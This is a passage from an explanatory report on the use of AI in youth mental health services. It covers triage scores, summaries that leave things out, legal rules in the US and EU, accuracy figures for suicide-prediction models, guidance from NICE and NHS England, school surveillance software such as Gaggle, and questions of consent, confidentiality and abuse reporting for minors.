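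| Treatment plan | A draft with options from guidelines | A choice made with the girl and her family | A plan that she won't follow is of no use |
| Session notes | A draft note | Corrections, and anything missing about risk | The next clinician may rely on the note alone |
| Tracking progress | A chart of scores over time | An explanation of any change, and a decision about treatment | The same change can have several causes |
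| Discharge | A draft letter to the GP | The decision to end treatment | After discharge, the team no longer sees her regularly and may not notice a relapse |

### Judgements inside the analysis

The table separates what software produces from what a professional decides, but people make clinical choices before the software produces anything. They choose which outcome to predict, which cut-off to use and which information to leave out.

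Even adding up the PHQ-9 involves a clinical judgement. Its last question asks about thoughts of being better off dead or of hurting oneself. A girl who answers "nearly every day" scores 3. If her other answers add up to 6, her total is 9, which is "mild" under the published rules. The arithmetic is correct, but a service that looks only at totals has decided to give this answer no more weight than the same answer about poor appetite.

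Two prototypes from the University of Sydney show the same thing in more complex tools. In *Weighing Costs and Benefits of Delay* (2025), McKenna, Chong and colleagues asked professionals about both prototypes, neither of which was in use in any service.

The first tool estimates how complex a young person's needs are, to help a service choose between short-term therapy and more intensive care from several professions. It gives the probability that the person belongs to each of three groups: early and mild symptoms, moderate symptoms with some impairment, or high and complex needs. The groups came from a latent class analysis of 1,284 people aged 12 to 25. This statistical method finds groups of people with similar patterns of answers, but researchers decide how many groups to keep and what to call them.

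The second tool predicts whether a person's ability to function in daily life will improve, stay the same or deteriorate over the next three months. Its developers used data from 718 young people in care. Functioning is a sensible outcome to predict, but it differs from distress. If a girl becomes more unhappy but keeps up with school, a prediction of "no change" could be correct even though her therapist is worried.

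The second tool uses eight factors, including self-harm, physical illness, disrupted sleep and whether the person is working or studying. None of them concerns family or friends, so a friend's worry, like the one in the last line of the girl's referral, would not affect the prediction.

Neither prototype specifies how high the probability must be for a service to act on it. Suppose a clinic gives intensive care to everyone with at least a 50% chance of high and complex needs. If it lowers the cut-off to 30%, it reaches more young people who need that care but also gives places to some who don't. The data can't determine the right cut-off, because that depends on how many places the clinic has and how harmful it would be to miss someone.

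McKenna and colleagues surveyed 57 Australian mental health professionals who had worked with people aged 12 to 30, and interviewed 15 of them. The survey asked about AI in general, and the answers roughly followed the division in the Illinois Act and SB 903. Of those surveyed, 82% considered AI important for improving administrative tasks, but about half rated it slightly important or not at all important for clinical assessment. Even so, 58% agreed that it would be useful in clinical decision-making.

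In the interviews about the two prototypes, the researchers used an example client for the first one who probably belonged to either the mildest or the most severe group and had no chance of being in the middle one. Several participants thought this was an error. It could be a legitimate result if the client's answers fitted two very different patterns, but a professional who can't tell a strange result from a faulty one is poorly placed to approve it.

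Almost all participants wanted to know how a tool had reached its rating, including which answers had led to it and which population the data came from. Most said they would trust their own judgement if they disagreed with the tool. Three supervisors, however, wanted less experienced colleagues to use such tools to notice their own biases. They saw a disagreement as a reason to assess the person further, whoever turned out to be right.

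The professionals were giving opinions about prototypes, and people don't always do what they expect to do. The researchers were asking about their own tools, and they recruited through social media and professional contacts, so the sample may have been unusually interested in AI. The interviews are better evidence of what the professionals wanted to see than of how often they would override a tool.

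### A chart that flags "deteriorating"

Suppose the girl has started therapy and fills in the PHQ-9 every two weeks. Her totals are 11, 12, 14 and 16. Software plots them and adds a red label that reads "deteriorating".

The chart is analysis, but the label depends on how large a rise has to be to count. Many researchers treat a change of five points on the PHQ-9 as clinically meaningful, while the NHS's talking therapies programme for adults requires six points to call a change reliable. The girl's total has risen by five, so the label would apply under the first threshold but not the second.

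Her therapist also has to work out what the rise means. The same scores could mean that the girl is getting worse, that she is in the middle of exams, or that she played down her symptoms in the first questionnaire and now trusts the therapist enough to answer honestly. The first explanation might call for a change of treatment, while the last suggests that therapy is going well.

Under SB 903, the therapist could have used the label after reviewing it. In Illinois she may be breaking the law, because a regulator could read "deteriorating" as a mental state the software has detected rather than a trend in the client's data. A developer could avoid most of this problem by having the chart show "up 5 points in six weeks" and leaving the interpretation to the therapist.

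If the therapist looks at the chart before each session, she'll see the rise with or without a red label. The label matters more if a busy service reviews only the clients whom the software flags, because the choice between five and six points then determines whether anyone discusses the girl that month.

### A summary that leaves out self-harm

In the next session, the girl describes an argument with a friend. Halfway through, she mentions that she used to cut herself, says she has stopped, and returns to the argument. The software condenses the 50-minute conversation into a one-page summary that covers the argument well but leaves out the self-harm.

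Under both texts, this is record-keeping, a form of supplementary support. In Illinois, the girl or her legal representative would have had to agree in writing before AI helped with a recorded session. Neither text expressly requires the therapist to check the note, which contains no recommendation or diagnosis for her to approve.

Deciding what to leave out of a clinical note requires clinical judgement. Therapists omit most of what their clients say, but they do so knowing that a passing remark about self-harm matters more than ten minutes about a friend, even when the client seems to think the opposite.

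Omissions are also harder to notice than mistakes. The therapist can check every sentence in the draft and find it true, but she has to remember the remark to notice that it is missing. If the service deletes recordings for privacy, she may have nothing else to check against. Two months later, a psychiatrist in an emergency department could read the note and conclude that the girl has no history of self-harm.

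The therapist can protect against this by writing down anything about risk before she opens the draft. The software could also list every passage that might refer to self-harm, for her to keep or dismiss. It would still miss some indirect remarks, but she would see the passages it had wrongly included, and deleting those is easier than recalling what is missing.

### A waiting list that no one re-reads

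In the final case, the psychologist has approved the category "routine" for the girl's referral. Software then orders the routine waiting list by risk score. Every week the clinic offers appointments to the ten people at the top, and nobody looks at the rest of the list.

If she starts in 84th place and the clinic works through the list by date of referral, she gets an appointment in the ninth week. With the scores, eight of each week's new referrals go in ahead of her, so she moves up only two places a week and reaches the top ten in the 38th week. The psychologist approved a category with a wait of up to 12 weeks, and nobody decided that she should wait nearly nine months.

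A developer could call ordering people by need "scheduling", which both SB 903 and the Illinois Act treat as administrative support. But SB 903's exception for scheduling did not cover anything that amounted to triage. Ordering people by need determines urgency, so a licensed professional would have had to review and approve the order. The Illinois Act contains no such limit on scheduling.

AB 1979, the broader bill that Newsom signed, probably applies to the risk score, but its main duty may not help the girl much. According to the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker*, a provider must take reasonable steps to ensure that a professional "retains the ability to exercise" independent judgement. A psychologist who could open the waiting list at any time arguably retains that ability even if they never open it.

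The stricter April version of AB 1979 would have required providers to ensure that "no clinical decision is based solely on the output" of a decision-support system, according to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026). That would have covered a waiting list ordered by AI much more clearly. The signed law bans AI from independently performing functions reserved for licensed professionals, but a board would have to decide that ordering a waiting list is one of them.

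A service can fix much of this without a new law. It can set a maximum wait that applies whatever the score, and have a professional re-read any referral that others have overtaken several times. It can also ask families to report changes, because the score is based on what the team knew on the day of the referral.

### When a score is itself a decision

In the waiting-list case, the software's ranking takes effect without human involvement, so in the EU it would fall under Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts solely automated decisions. It is less clear whether Article 22 applies when a psychologist signs every triage decision but nearly always follows the score. The SCHUFA judgment (C-634/21) of December 2023 is the closest the EU's Court of Justice has come to answering this.

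A lender refused a woman in Germany a loan after SCHUFA, a credit-scoring company, gave her a negative score. She asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but said the weight it gave each item was a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions.

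The court considered each condition in Article 22. It read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a probability. The calculation was automatic, and the score had a significant effect because, according to the German court that referred the case, lenders almost always refused a loan when the score was too low.

The judges were also concerned that counting only the lender's refusal as a decision would leave a gap in protection. SCHUFA would not have to explain how it had calculated the score, and the lender couldn't because it didn't know.

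A triage score could meet the same conditions. If a developer runs the model on its own servers and sends scores to clinics that nearly always follow them, the developer's position resembles SCHUFA's. The developer might therefore be making automated decisions about children, and might have to explain them, even though a psychologist signs each one. If the clinic runs the model itself, the concern about a gap in legal protection is weaker, because the same organisation calculates the score and makes the final decision. The SCHUFA judgment came after Britain left the EU, so British courts may take it into account but don't have to follow it.

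The court did not define how strongly an organisation has to "draw" on a score. To test how much psychologists rely on the scores, an organisation could have them triage a sample of referrals before seeing the scores, and then count how often they change their decisions once they have seen them. This would be a better test than counting how often they agree with the model, because a good model and a careful psychologist should often reach the same conclusion independently.

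The service should also calculate override rates separately for high and low scores. Suppose a team handles 100 referrals and the model scores 20 of them high and 80 low. The psychologists study the 20 closely and change the suggested category for ten, but change only one of the 80. Their overall override rate is 11%, which looks like independent judgement. But the rate for children with low scores, including the girl, is just over 1%, and a court could reasonably conclude that the score had determined how long they would wait.

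## Why is a model's prediction not enough to decide about a young person?

A psychologist who always adopts the model's triage category will be wrong as often as the model is. When an outcome is rare, as suicide attempts are, most of the young people a model flags may never have it, even if the model's accuracy figures look good. The same arithmetic applies to paper questionnaires.

### Rare outcomes and false alarms

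Three figures describe how well a model sorts people:

- **Sensitivity** is the share of people who will have the outcome whom the model flags.
- **Specificity** is the share of people who won't have the outcome whom the model leaves unflagged.
- **Positive predictive value** is the share of flagged people who go on to have the outcome.

A professional who receives a flag most needs to know the positive predictive value. It depends on the sensitivity and specificity, but also on the base rate, which is the share of the whole group who will have the outcome:

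Positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [(sensitivity × base rate) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

The numbers in the table below are invented for illustration. One model, with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, assesses 10,000 pupils in ordinary schools and 10,000 patients in clinics. The outcome is 20 times as common among the patients.

| | Schools (base rate 0.5%) | Clinics (base rate 10%) |
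|---|---|---|
| Will have the outcome | 50 | 1,000 |
| Correctly flagged | 40 | 800 |
| Missed | 10 | 200 |
| Wrongly flagged | 995 | 900 |
| Total flagged | 1,035 | 1,700 |
| Positive predictive value | 3.9% | 47% |
| Risk among those not flagged | 0.1% | 2.4% |

In the schools, about 96 of every 100 flags are wrong. Sending every flagged pupil to a crisis team would put 995 pupils through that unnecessarily to reach 40 who would have the outcome. A flagged pupil is still nearly eight times as likely to have the outcome as the average pupil. That could justify a quiet conversation, although 1,035 conversations of 20 minutes each would take 345 hours.

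In the clinics, nearly half of the flagged patients have the outcome. A flag is therefore a good reason to see a patient soon, but a weak reason to admit her to hospital, because she is still slightly more likely not to have the outcome. The model also misses 200 patients who do have it. An unflagged patient has a 2.4% risk, almost five times that of the average pupil, so "low risk" in a clinic can mean a higher risk than is normal in a school.

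The clinic's base rate is plausible for serious illness. *Annual Research Review*, a review of psychosis in children and adolescents, describes a study that followed everyone born in Finland in 1987. Of those who had attended child and adolescent psychiatry services, 13% had been diagnosed with a psychotic or bipolar disorder by age 28 or 29. But those diagnoses were made over many years, and a triage team wants to know about the next few weeks or months, when far fewer patients will have the outcome.

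Adjusting the model's cut-off does not solve the problem, because reducing false alarms means missing more young people at risk. Su and colleagues built a US model for predicting suicide attempts from the records of 41,721 patients aged 10 to 18. With specificity set at 90%, it found 53% to 62% of those who later attempted suicide, according to the review *Machine Learning Models for Predicting Mental Health Crises in Adolescents* (2025). At a specificity of about 95%, it found only 38%.

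### What studies of young people have found

Real models for suicide and self-harm usually have lower sensitivity than the one in the illustration. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) pooled 53 studies of people of all ages, with 35 million records in total. In studies that counted outcomes across a whole group of patients, the models flagged 45% of those who died by suicide and 46% of those who went to hospital after self-harm. The positive predictive values were 6% for suicide and 17% for self-harm. The researchers concluded that the models were too inaccurate to screen people or to decide who gets treatment.

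Three American studies in the review covered patients aged 10 to 24, and their positive predictive values were all between 5% and 7%. The largest tested a model on 57,055 patients in three hospital systems. The model identified 59% of those who later harmed themselves, but only about one in 15 of the patients it flagged did so.

In another study from the same review, of 600 children aged 10 to 17 in emergency departments, the model had a positive predictive value of 90%. The model was more accurate than most, but the value was higher mainly because the researchers selected their sample so that 47% of the children had the outcome. If 1% had it, as is more typical of hospital patients, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a positive predictive value of about 10%.

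Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) reported more favourable results in *Predictive Performance of Machine Learning for Suicide in Adolescents*, which combined 42 studies of people aged 11 to 20. For suicide attempts, the models had a pooled sensitivity of 80% and an area under the curve of 0.84. The two reviews' results probably differ partly because of what each included. Spittal and colleagues excluded self-reported outcomes and analysed artificially balanced samples separately, while Liu and colleagues accepted a wider range of studies.

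Even with these better figures, most of the students a model flagged in a school would not attempt suicide. The type of model that did best at predicting suicide attempts had a sensitivity of 81% and a specificity of 84%. With a base rate of 0.5%, its positive predictive value would be about 2.5%, meaning that about one in 40 flagged students would attempt suicide. Only five of the 42 studies also tested their models on people from outside the original dataset (external validation).

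Several newer studies show how much a model's performance depends on the setting. *Predicting suicide attempts in a high-risk clinical cohort of adolescents using machine-learning* (Hertel, Strahm and colleagues, 2026) followed patients at a German clinic for young people who self-harm or take serious risks. *Digital Phenotyping for Adolescent Mental Health* (2026) used smartphone data from school pupils, and *Developing a suicide risk prediction model for hospitalized adolescents with depression* (2025) used data from one centre in China. The table also includes the Welsh model for children receiving social care.

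| Study | Young people | Outcome | Performance | Tested at another site? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hertel and colleagues | 255 patients aged 12–17 | Suicide attempt within two years | Best model: sensitivity 56%, specificity 82%, positive predictive value 67% | No |
| *Digital Phenotyping for Adolescent Mental Health* | Adolescents in schools, including 45 in the external test | Suicidal thoughts | Balanced accuracy 0.77, and 0.63 in the external test | Yes, at five other schools |
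| *Developing a suicide risk prediction model for hospitalized adolescents with depression* | Adolescents in hospital with depression | Suicide risk | Area under the curve 0.84 in the training data and 0.72 in the test data | No |
| *Machine learning for prediction of childhood mental health problems in social care* | 26,820 children aged 10–17 in Wales | A mental health problem known to services | Area under the curve 0.75 | No |

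The positive predictive value of 67% at the German clinic is high mainly because 38% of the patients attempted suicide during the two years. Even there, the best model missed about 42 of the 96 patients who attempted suicide. Hertel and colleagues consider such misses less acceptable in a clinic than in the general population, because a much larger share of patients are at risk.

In the smartphone study, the model lost about half of its advantage over guessing in predicting suicidal thoughts when the researchers tried it at other schools. They measured this by balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, on which guessing would score 0.5. The model's accuracy for general mental health risk stayed about the same. Both results are uncertain because the external test included only 45 pupils.

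*Evaluating model generalizability for suicide attempt risk prediction* (Josselyn, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem in models for other age groups, which did not transfer directly from one health system to another. A clinic that buys a model therefore needs to test it on its own patients, whatever accuracy the developer reports.

Some studies that use the word "prediction" do not forecast anything. *Machine learning–based prediction of suicide attempts among adolescents* (So and Yeo, 2026) analysed 448,798 responses to Korean school surveys. Each pupil answered the questions about hopelessness, stress and suicide attempts at the same time, so the model learned which answers occur together and cannot show who will attempt suicide next year.

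### When a weak prediction can still be useful

A model with a low positive predictive value can still be useful. Spittal and colleagues describe a study of patients with mental health appointments in which the 5% with the highest scores accounted for 43% of suicide attempts over the next 90 days. A service with a few spare places on a helpful programme would reach more people who need it by using those scores than by drawing names at random.

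They also cite a simulation in which cognitive behavioural therapy was worth its cost even if the model that selected patients had a sensitivity of only 36%, as long as its specificity was 95%. They object that more than half of the people who go on to harm themselves would fall below the cut-off and miss the therapy.

That objection is much stronger if the service uses the score to withhold help. If every patient gets a proper assessment and those with high scores also get an extra phone call, false alarms take up some staff time, but the patients the model misses are no worse off than before, unless the calls take staff away from them. If the service instead cancels the assessment for everyone with a low score, the patients the model misses lose their best chance of having someone notice that they need help.

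A model's flag is also more likely to be right when the outcome it predicts is more common. *Artificial intelligence as decision support for adolescent depression and anxiety* (2026) argues that the most defensible near-term use of AI in this area is to find young people who may need closer assessment. Mental health problems in general are far more common than suicide attempts. About 16% of children in the UK have one, and at that rate the model in the illustration would be correct for about 60% of the children it flagged.

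### Errors that accuracy figures can hide

To calculate sensitivity or specificity, researchers need to know who really had the outcome. They usually rely on records, which can be wrong or incomplete.

*Machine learning for prediction of childhood mental health problems in social care* counted a child as having a mental health problem if a doctor had diagnosed one, or if the child had received CAMHS care or was waiting for it. A depressed child whom nobody had diagnosed or referred therefore counted as healthy. A high score for her would have counted as a false alarm, and a low score as a correct prediction.

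The model therefore partly predicts who gets noticed. This may help explain an odd result in the Welsh data, where children with no record of dental checks or immunisations seemed to have a lower risk of mental health problems. Families who have little contact with dentists and doctors may also be less likely to get a referral to CAMHS. The researchers suggested other explanations, including chance.

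Emergency department records have the same problem. *Electronic Health Record Phenotyping of Pediatric Suicide-Related Emergency Department Visits* (2024) compared diagnostic codes with experts' readings of the full records of 2,702 young people. Staff often left out the codes for self-harm and suicidal thoughts, especially for preadolescents, boys, and Black and Hispanic patients. A model that learns from those codes will tend to underestimate the risk in these groups, and testing it against the same codes will not reveal the error.

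Better data can reduce this problem. When the researchers gave their algorithms more information, such as other psychiatric diagnoses and whether the hospital had detained the patient, the algorithms found more of the missing cases and the differences between groups shrank. For *Detecting Pediatric Emergency Service Use for Suicide and Self-Harm* (2026), experts labeled 3,828 visits by reading the clinical notes. These labels are a more reliable standard than codes, but producing them took 28,861 notes.

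A parent, a teacher and a teenager see different parts of the teenager's life, and each may leave something out. Suppose a 15-year-old girl's parents describe her as irritable, her teacher thinks she is quiet but fine, and she says she hardly sleeps. A model trained on parents' questionnaires will predict what parents would report. That may be useful for behaviour at home, but it is a poor guide to thoughts she hides from her parents. A professional can ask all three and try to find out why they disagree.

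Training models on adults' data adds another source of error, because children develop quickly and the same sign can mean different things at 8, 13 and 25. *The pediatric AI readiness framework* (Sezgin and Boch, 2026) cites a review of medical AI devices cleared for use with children, which found that only 19% had used children's data in training. The figure covers all of medicine, so the share in mental health could be higher or lower.

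Testing a model on some teenagers is not enough either. One study that Spittal and colleagues reviewed tested a model on 530,639 patients aged 13 and over. The model's overall sensitivity was 49%, but that figure does not show how well it worked for the 13-year-olds, so a youth service should ask for results by age group.

A service should also ask for results by sex and ethnicity. In the Welsh study, the best model missed every Black child in the test data who had a recorded mental health problem, a sensitivity of zero. The data included few Black children, so the true sensitivity may be above zero, but no service could safely use the model for them on this evidence. The model was also more likely to miss problems in girls than in boys.

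A professional who reviews one referral at a time is unlikely to notice a pattern like this, because each low score may look plausible by itself. Finding it takes an audit that compares the scores with what later happened to the children in each group.

### What clinical guidance recommends

In England, the main guidance on self-harm rejects risk prediction as a basis for care. This guidance is *Self-harm* (NG225, 2022), from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service on treatment. According to the University of Manchester's summary, *Clinical guidelines on risk assessment*, the guideline says professionals should not use risk assessment tools and scales to predict suicide or repeated self-harm, or to decide who gets treatment or who leaves care. It says they should focus instead on what the person needs and how to keep them safe.

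The guideline also advises against sorting people into low, medium and high risk. It is not mandatory, and professionals are expected to use their judgement, but a service would need a good reason to ignore it. Nine months after the guideline was published, the *Letter to Education Providers and Members of Psychological Professions Workforce Stakeholder Group* (2023) reminded universities and professional bodies to follow it, and put the positive predictive value of suicide risk tools at under 5%.

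NICE had conventional scales in mind more than machine learning. But Spittal and colleagues found that machine learning models predict no better than those scales, and they saw no compelling reason to change the guidelines.

NHS England's later guidance, *Staying Safe from Suicide*, goes further and calls fixed risk categories "unacceptable", according to a summary by the training company NB Medical. It notes that staff had judged 80% of the mental health patients who died by suicide to be at low risk at their last contact. The categories may still have contained some information. If staff rate 95% of patients as low risk, and 80% of the deaths occur among them, a patient in the small high-risk group is nearly five times as likely to die as one in the low-risk group. But a service that concentrated on the high-risk group would overlook four in five of the patients who die.

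*Assessment and management of self-harm and suicide risk in young people* (Mughal, Ougrin and colleagues, 2025) advises clinicians not to rely solely on scores or risk categories when they choose treatment, and recommends a personalised assessment of unmet needs for every young person. This is slightly softer than NICE's wording on prediction because it allows clinicians to use a score as one piece of information, which NICE's wording does not.

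American guidance distinguishes screening for suicide risk from screening for suicidal thoughts, though the two are easy to confuse. Spittal and colleagues note that the US Preventive Services Task Force does not advise family doctors to screen their patients for suicide risk, but that the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, recommends that behavioural health services screen all patients over 12 for suicidal thoughts. Asking a teenager whether she is thinking about suicide gives her a chance to talk about it now, which a risk score calculated from her records does not.

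Some researchers dispute NICE's position. They criticise the evidence set out in its *Evidence review for risk assessment and formulation* (2022) and want future versions to take account of better studies. Such studies are under way. In *External validation, recalibration and updating of the OxSATS risk model*, Lagerberg, Yukhnenko and colleagues (2026) took a Swedish tool that predicts suicide after self-harm, tested it on patients at an English hospital and adjusted it to the new setting. The study was not specific to young people.

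NICE's guideline NG225 does not clearly cover the 15-year-old girl, because it is about people who have harmed themselves and nobody has recorded that she has. But her friend's worry could well be about self-harm, and the model's suggestion of a routine wait depends on a prediction of self-harm. A service that used the score to set her wait would be making the kind of decision that NICE advises against.

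### What happens after a school alert

School monitoring software shows what can happen when an organisation acts on a flag. Schools in the United States commonly use it to look for signs of self-harm, violence or abuse. *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* (2025) cites a survey in which nine out of ten secondary school teachers said their school used it, although there are no up-to-date public figures on how many schools do.

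The companies rarely publish their false alarm rates, so the best figures come from individual school districts. In *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (2025), Lurye reports an Associated Press analysis of records from Lawrence, Kansas, where a product called Gaggle sent the school district more than 1,200 alerts in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, including over 200 set off by pupils' homework.

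That is a much better rate than the 3.9% in the school illustration, partly because the tasks differ. Gaggle looks for worrying text a pupil has already written, while the model in the illustration predicts something that has not happened yet. Gaggle also has people check the flagged material first. Lawrence Public Schools tells families that the company combines AI with "trained safety experts". Even after this check, roughly two alerts in three were non-issues. A lawsuit by current and former pupils alleges that outside contractors do these reviews, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database.

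The Gaggle software sometimes acted before anyone at the school could check. It flagged pictures from a photography class as nudity, and the originals disappeared automatically from the pupils' school accounts. The pupils could prove the software wrong only because some of them had kept copies elsewhere. The district later changed the settings to reduce false alerts.

Fortune (2025) reported that school monitoring software in Vancouver, Washington, flagged more than 1,000 documents for suicide and nearly 800 for threats of violence. Many alerts were serious, but many others were false. Within a year, nearly 2,200 pupils, about 10% of enrolment, had triggered an alert, according to Value the Markets' *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence*. One had written a short story with a mildly violent scene. A school counsellor there saw some value even in less serious alerts, because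 they gave her a reason to meet pupils she did not know.

The harm a false alarm does depends on who responds to it. In Tennessee, a 13-year-old girl made an offensive joke about killing Mexicans in a chat with friends who had been teasing her about her tan. Police arrested her the same morning, and her mother says the girl was strip-searched and spent the night in a cell. A court ordered eight weeks of house arrest, 20 days at an alternative school and a psychological evaluation. Gaggle's chief executive told Lurye that the school had not used the product as intended, and that he wished it had treated the joke as a "teachable moment".

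State law was part of the reason, because Tennessee requires schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately. A counsellor who read the whole conversation might have understood the joke, but the law leaves little time to read it.

Mental health alerts can lead to compulsory measures too. In Polk County, Florida, officers reported that nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years had led to 72 involuntary hospitalisation cases, about one for every seven alerts. Florida law allows involuntary hospitalisation if a person poses a risk to themselves or others. Some of those pupils may have been in real danger, and the figures do not show how many. But a lawyer who works on such cases told Lurye that many children remember the experience as traumatic.

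School officials in Lawrence credit the software with detecting dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. They may be right, but without a comparison nobody can tell how many of those pupils would have got help anyway, or how many others the software missed. Value the Markets' *Takeaways from our investigation on AI-powered school surveillance* cites a 2023 report by the research organisation RAND that found only "scant evidence" of benefits or risks. Report co-author Benjamin Boudreaux said that more alerts would not improve suicide prevention in schools that lack counsellors.

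Smith reports in *School District Seeks Dismissal of Spying Suit* that the Lawrence school district replaced Gaggle with a similar monitoring product from another company during the lawsuit.

### Professionals also predict poorly

The argument from error is limited because professionals make the same kind of mistake. Hertel and colleagues note that clinical judgement and structured tools have both predicted suicidal behaviour only slightly better than chance. The University of Manchester's *Risk assessment scales, categories and tools should not be used* cites a study of patients who had self-harmed, in which most risk scales did no better than clinicians' or patients' own ratings, and some did considerably worse. Whether statistical rules beat clinicians in general is a separate question, but a psychologist who only replaces the model's prediction with his own may not improve on it.

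The argument for professional review therefore depends on what professionals can do after a model flags a young person. They can ask about things that are not in the data, work out why the person is in difficulty, and choose a response that fits.

Software can check some of its predictions by asking the young person. *The Alongside Digital Wellness Program for Youth* describes a school chatbot that scans messages for signs of danger and, if it finds one, asks the pupil whether it has understood correctly. If the pupil confirms a severe problem, the chatbot gives her a crisis line, helps her write a safety plan and alerts school staff. If she denies it, a member of the company's clinical team reads the chat within 24 hours. This review is sensible because a pupil in danger may have good reasons to say no.

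Spittal and colleagues recommend that clinicians work with the patient to understand her history, the problems that could change, upcoming events, and what helps to protect her. Two girls with the same score may need quite different help if one is being bullied and the other dreads the anniversary of her father's death. The researchers also suggest studying whether machine learning could help to identify the changeable problems in a particular patient's life.

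Choosing a response often does not require a prediction. Safety planning, brief follow-up contact and some talking therapies have reduced repeated self-harm in people who had been to hospital for it, and a service can offer these without first sorting patients by risk. The evidence is weaker for adolescents. Hertel and colleagues point out that nearly all the programmes tested on adolescents who had already attempted suicide showed no significant effect. A professional who asks the right questions may therefore still have no proven treatment to offer.

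In the invented case, the psychologist can ring the school and find out why the friend is worried. If the friend has seen cuts on the girl's arm, he can make the referral urgent because of information the model could not have taken into account. If the teacher knows nothing more, he still has to choose a category and may choose wrongly. But he can speak to the girl and her parents that week, tell them whom to call if things get worse, and bring the appointment forward if the conversation worries him.

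## What about being young strengthens the case for human judgement?

When the psychologist rings the 15-year-old girl's parents, he has to decide how much to tell them. If she were an adult, he would normally ask her first, and she would decide whether software could record her appointments. Because she is a minor, her parents have a say in her care and professionals have extra duties to protect her. She is also still developing, so what is true of her at 15 may not be true at 17.

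All of these differences are reasons to involve a person, but few require a person to review every output. Most call for a professional at particular moments, such as before a letter goes to a patient's parents, or for a different kind of safeguard.

### Who can agree to AI, and who can refuse it

Parents usually give permission for a minor's care, and the child gives assent, meaning she agrees as far as she understands. In England, a 16-year-old can usually consent alone, and a younger child can if she understands the treatment well enough. American states set different ages for consent, often depending on the type of care.

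Parents who accept an appointment may not know that software will record it, so agreeing to treatment is not the same as agreeing to AI. Sezgin and Boch recommend telling families whether AI contributed to a recommendation, what the tool is meant to do, how uncertain its output is and how the service protects their data. Families should also be told that the clinician remains accountable and can override the tool. Most families do not need to know how the model works, and an explanation may only confuse them.

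Suppose a girl's parents agree to her therapist using a note-writing tool, but she doesn't want software recording what she says about her friends. In many places her parents' permission would be enough. But she may say very little while the tool is on, and switching it off only means a few more minutes of typing for her therapist. If a tool mainly saves staff time, it should normally stay off when either the parents or the young person refuses.

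A triage model is harder to refuse because it analyses the referral before anyone in the service has met the young person. The service would have to ask for consent on the referral form, and have a professional triage her without a score if the family refused. Of the 143 US bills that Shumate and colleagues reviewed, only four explicitly required informed consent to AI in mental health care, and no more than 18 let people choose a human service instead.

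Families care about these choices. Firth, Aicardi and colleagues (2025), in *Technology matters*, read science fiction stories about a proposed AI tool to six parents and 12 young people aged 13 to 18, then discussed the stories with them. The parents reacted strongly to the idea that families might have to hand over personal data to get help. They also wanted consent to be continuous, so that agreeing once would not cover every later use. Family peer workers in Melbourne, who have themselves supported a young person with mental health problems, told Orygen that services should not assume young people fully understand the technology.

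Consent requires a clear question beforehand and a way to get the same care without AI. Reviewing every output doesn't replace consent, because if nobody agreed to the recording, a therapist who corrects the draft note perfectly has still used it without permission.

### What parents and schools find out

One of the London note-writing tools drafts a letter to the GP and the family after each appointment. If the girl tells her therapist that she is attracted to other girls, the draft could include that, and the letter would reveal it to her parents. Sending it could do serious harm even if every sentence is accurate.

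For *Perception of AI Use in Youth Mental Health Services*, Ding and Barbic (2025) interviewed 23 people connected with Foundry, a network of youth services in British Columbia. One staff member described a young person who was questioning their sexuality and had said, "I could never tell my parents". Someone has to decide what parents need to know to keep their child safe and what the child may keep private. That decision depends on the family, and the transcript a model works from may contain very little about them.

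Confidentiality is therefore a reason for professionals to review every output that goes to a parent or a school, but a much weaker reason to review outputs that stay within the clinical team.

*Children and adolescents' views on artificial intelligence in pediatric healthcare* (Reinhart, Kerth and colleagues, 2026) reports on focus groups with 58 people aged 8 to 17 in Germany. The participants disagreed about whether parents should have routine access to the AI's findings. One younger adolescent imagined walking past a smoker and having a health app detect nicotine and tell her parents that she had been smoking. A child in another group pointed out that an illness can get worse if the parents don't know about it. The participants did agree that critical findings should automatically bring in people who could help, and most wanted a clinician to explain the findings to the parents before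 the child heard them.

Young adults in Australia proposed a different compromise. *Young people's perceptions and recommendations for conversational generative artificial intelligence* (Poulsen, Hickie and colleagues, 2026) reports on workshops about Mia, a prototype chatbot that asks about a person's mental health, summarises their needs and suggests treatment options. The participants wanted to keep the conversations private and decide for themselves whether to share them. Clinicians would see only what the AI produced from them, such as summaries, recommendations and risk warnings.

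Showing clinicians only a summary of what a young person wrote protects less privacy than it appears to, because a good summary can reveal what he wanted to hide. It also makes warnings harder to check, because a clinician who sees "elevated risk" but not the words behind it can't tell a song lyric from a plan. She can ask him what happened or ask to see the passage. That is reasonable in most cases, but it works badly at night if nobody can reach him.

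### Reporting abuse

As part of safeguarding, which means protecting children from abuse and neglect, therapists and teachers in the United States must report suspected child abuse to the authorities. Professionals elsewhere have similar duties, and these duties fall on people. If a girl tells a clinic's chatbot that her stepfather comes into her room at night, she is no safer until a person finds out.

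Youth mental health professionals whom Orygen consulted asked how mandatory reporting would work when a young person discloses a risk to an AI tool. Legislators have paid little attention to this question. In the 50-state review, Shumate and colleagues found eight bills that required a plan for responding to suicidal thoughts or threats, but only one that dealt with reporting abuse.

That bill was *TX HB1265*, which Schatzline filed in November 2024. The text published by the Texas Legislature would have required a licensed professional to be available at all times to anyone receiving mental health services through AI, and to intervene if the person threatened to harm themselves or others, or reported the abuse or neglect of a child. The professional would have had to be available to review the person's progress, but would not have had to read every message. In practice, software would often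 have had to notice such a threat or report first.

Software can pick up a direct statement about abuse, but children also hint. A boy who writes that he hates it when his mother works nights may only miss her, or he may be afraid of whoever looks after him. A professional who reads the whole conversation is more likely to wonder which it is. Safeguarding is therefore the best argument for having a person read every conversation in services that invite children to talk to a chatbot. It would be cheaper to have a professional read any possible disclosure the same day and check a sample of the rest, but some of the hints would be missed.

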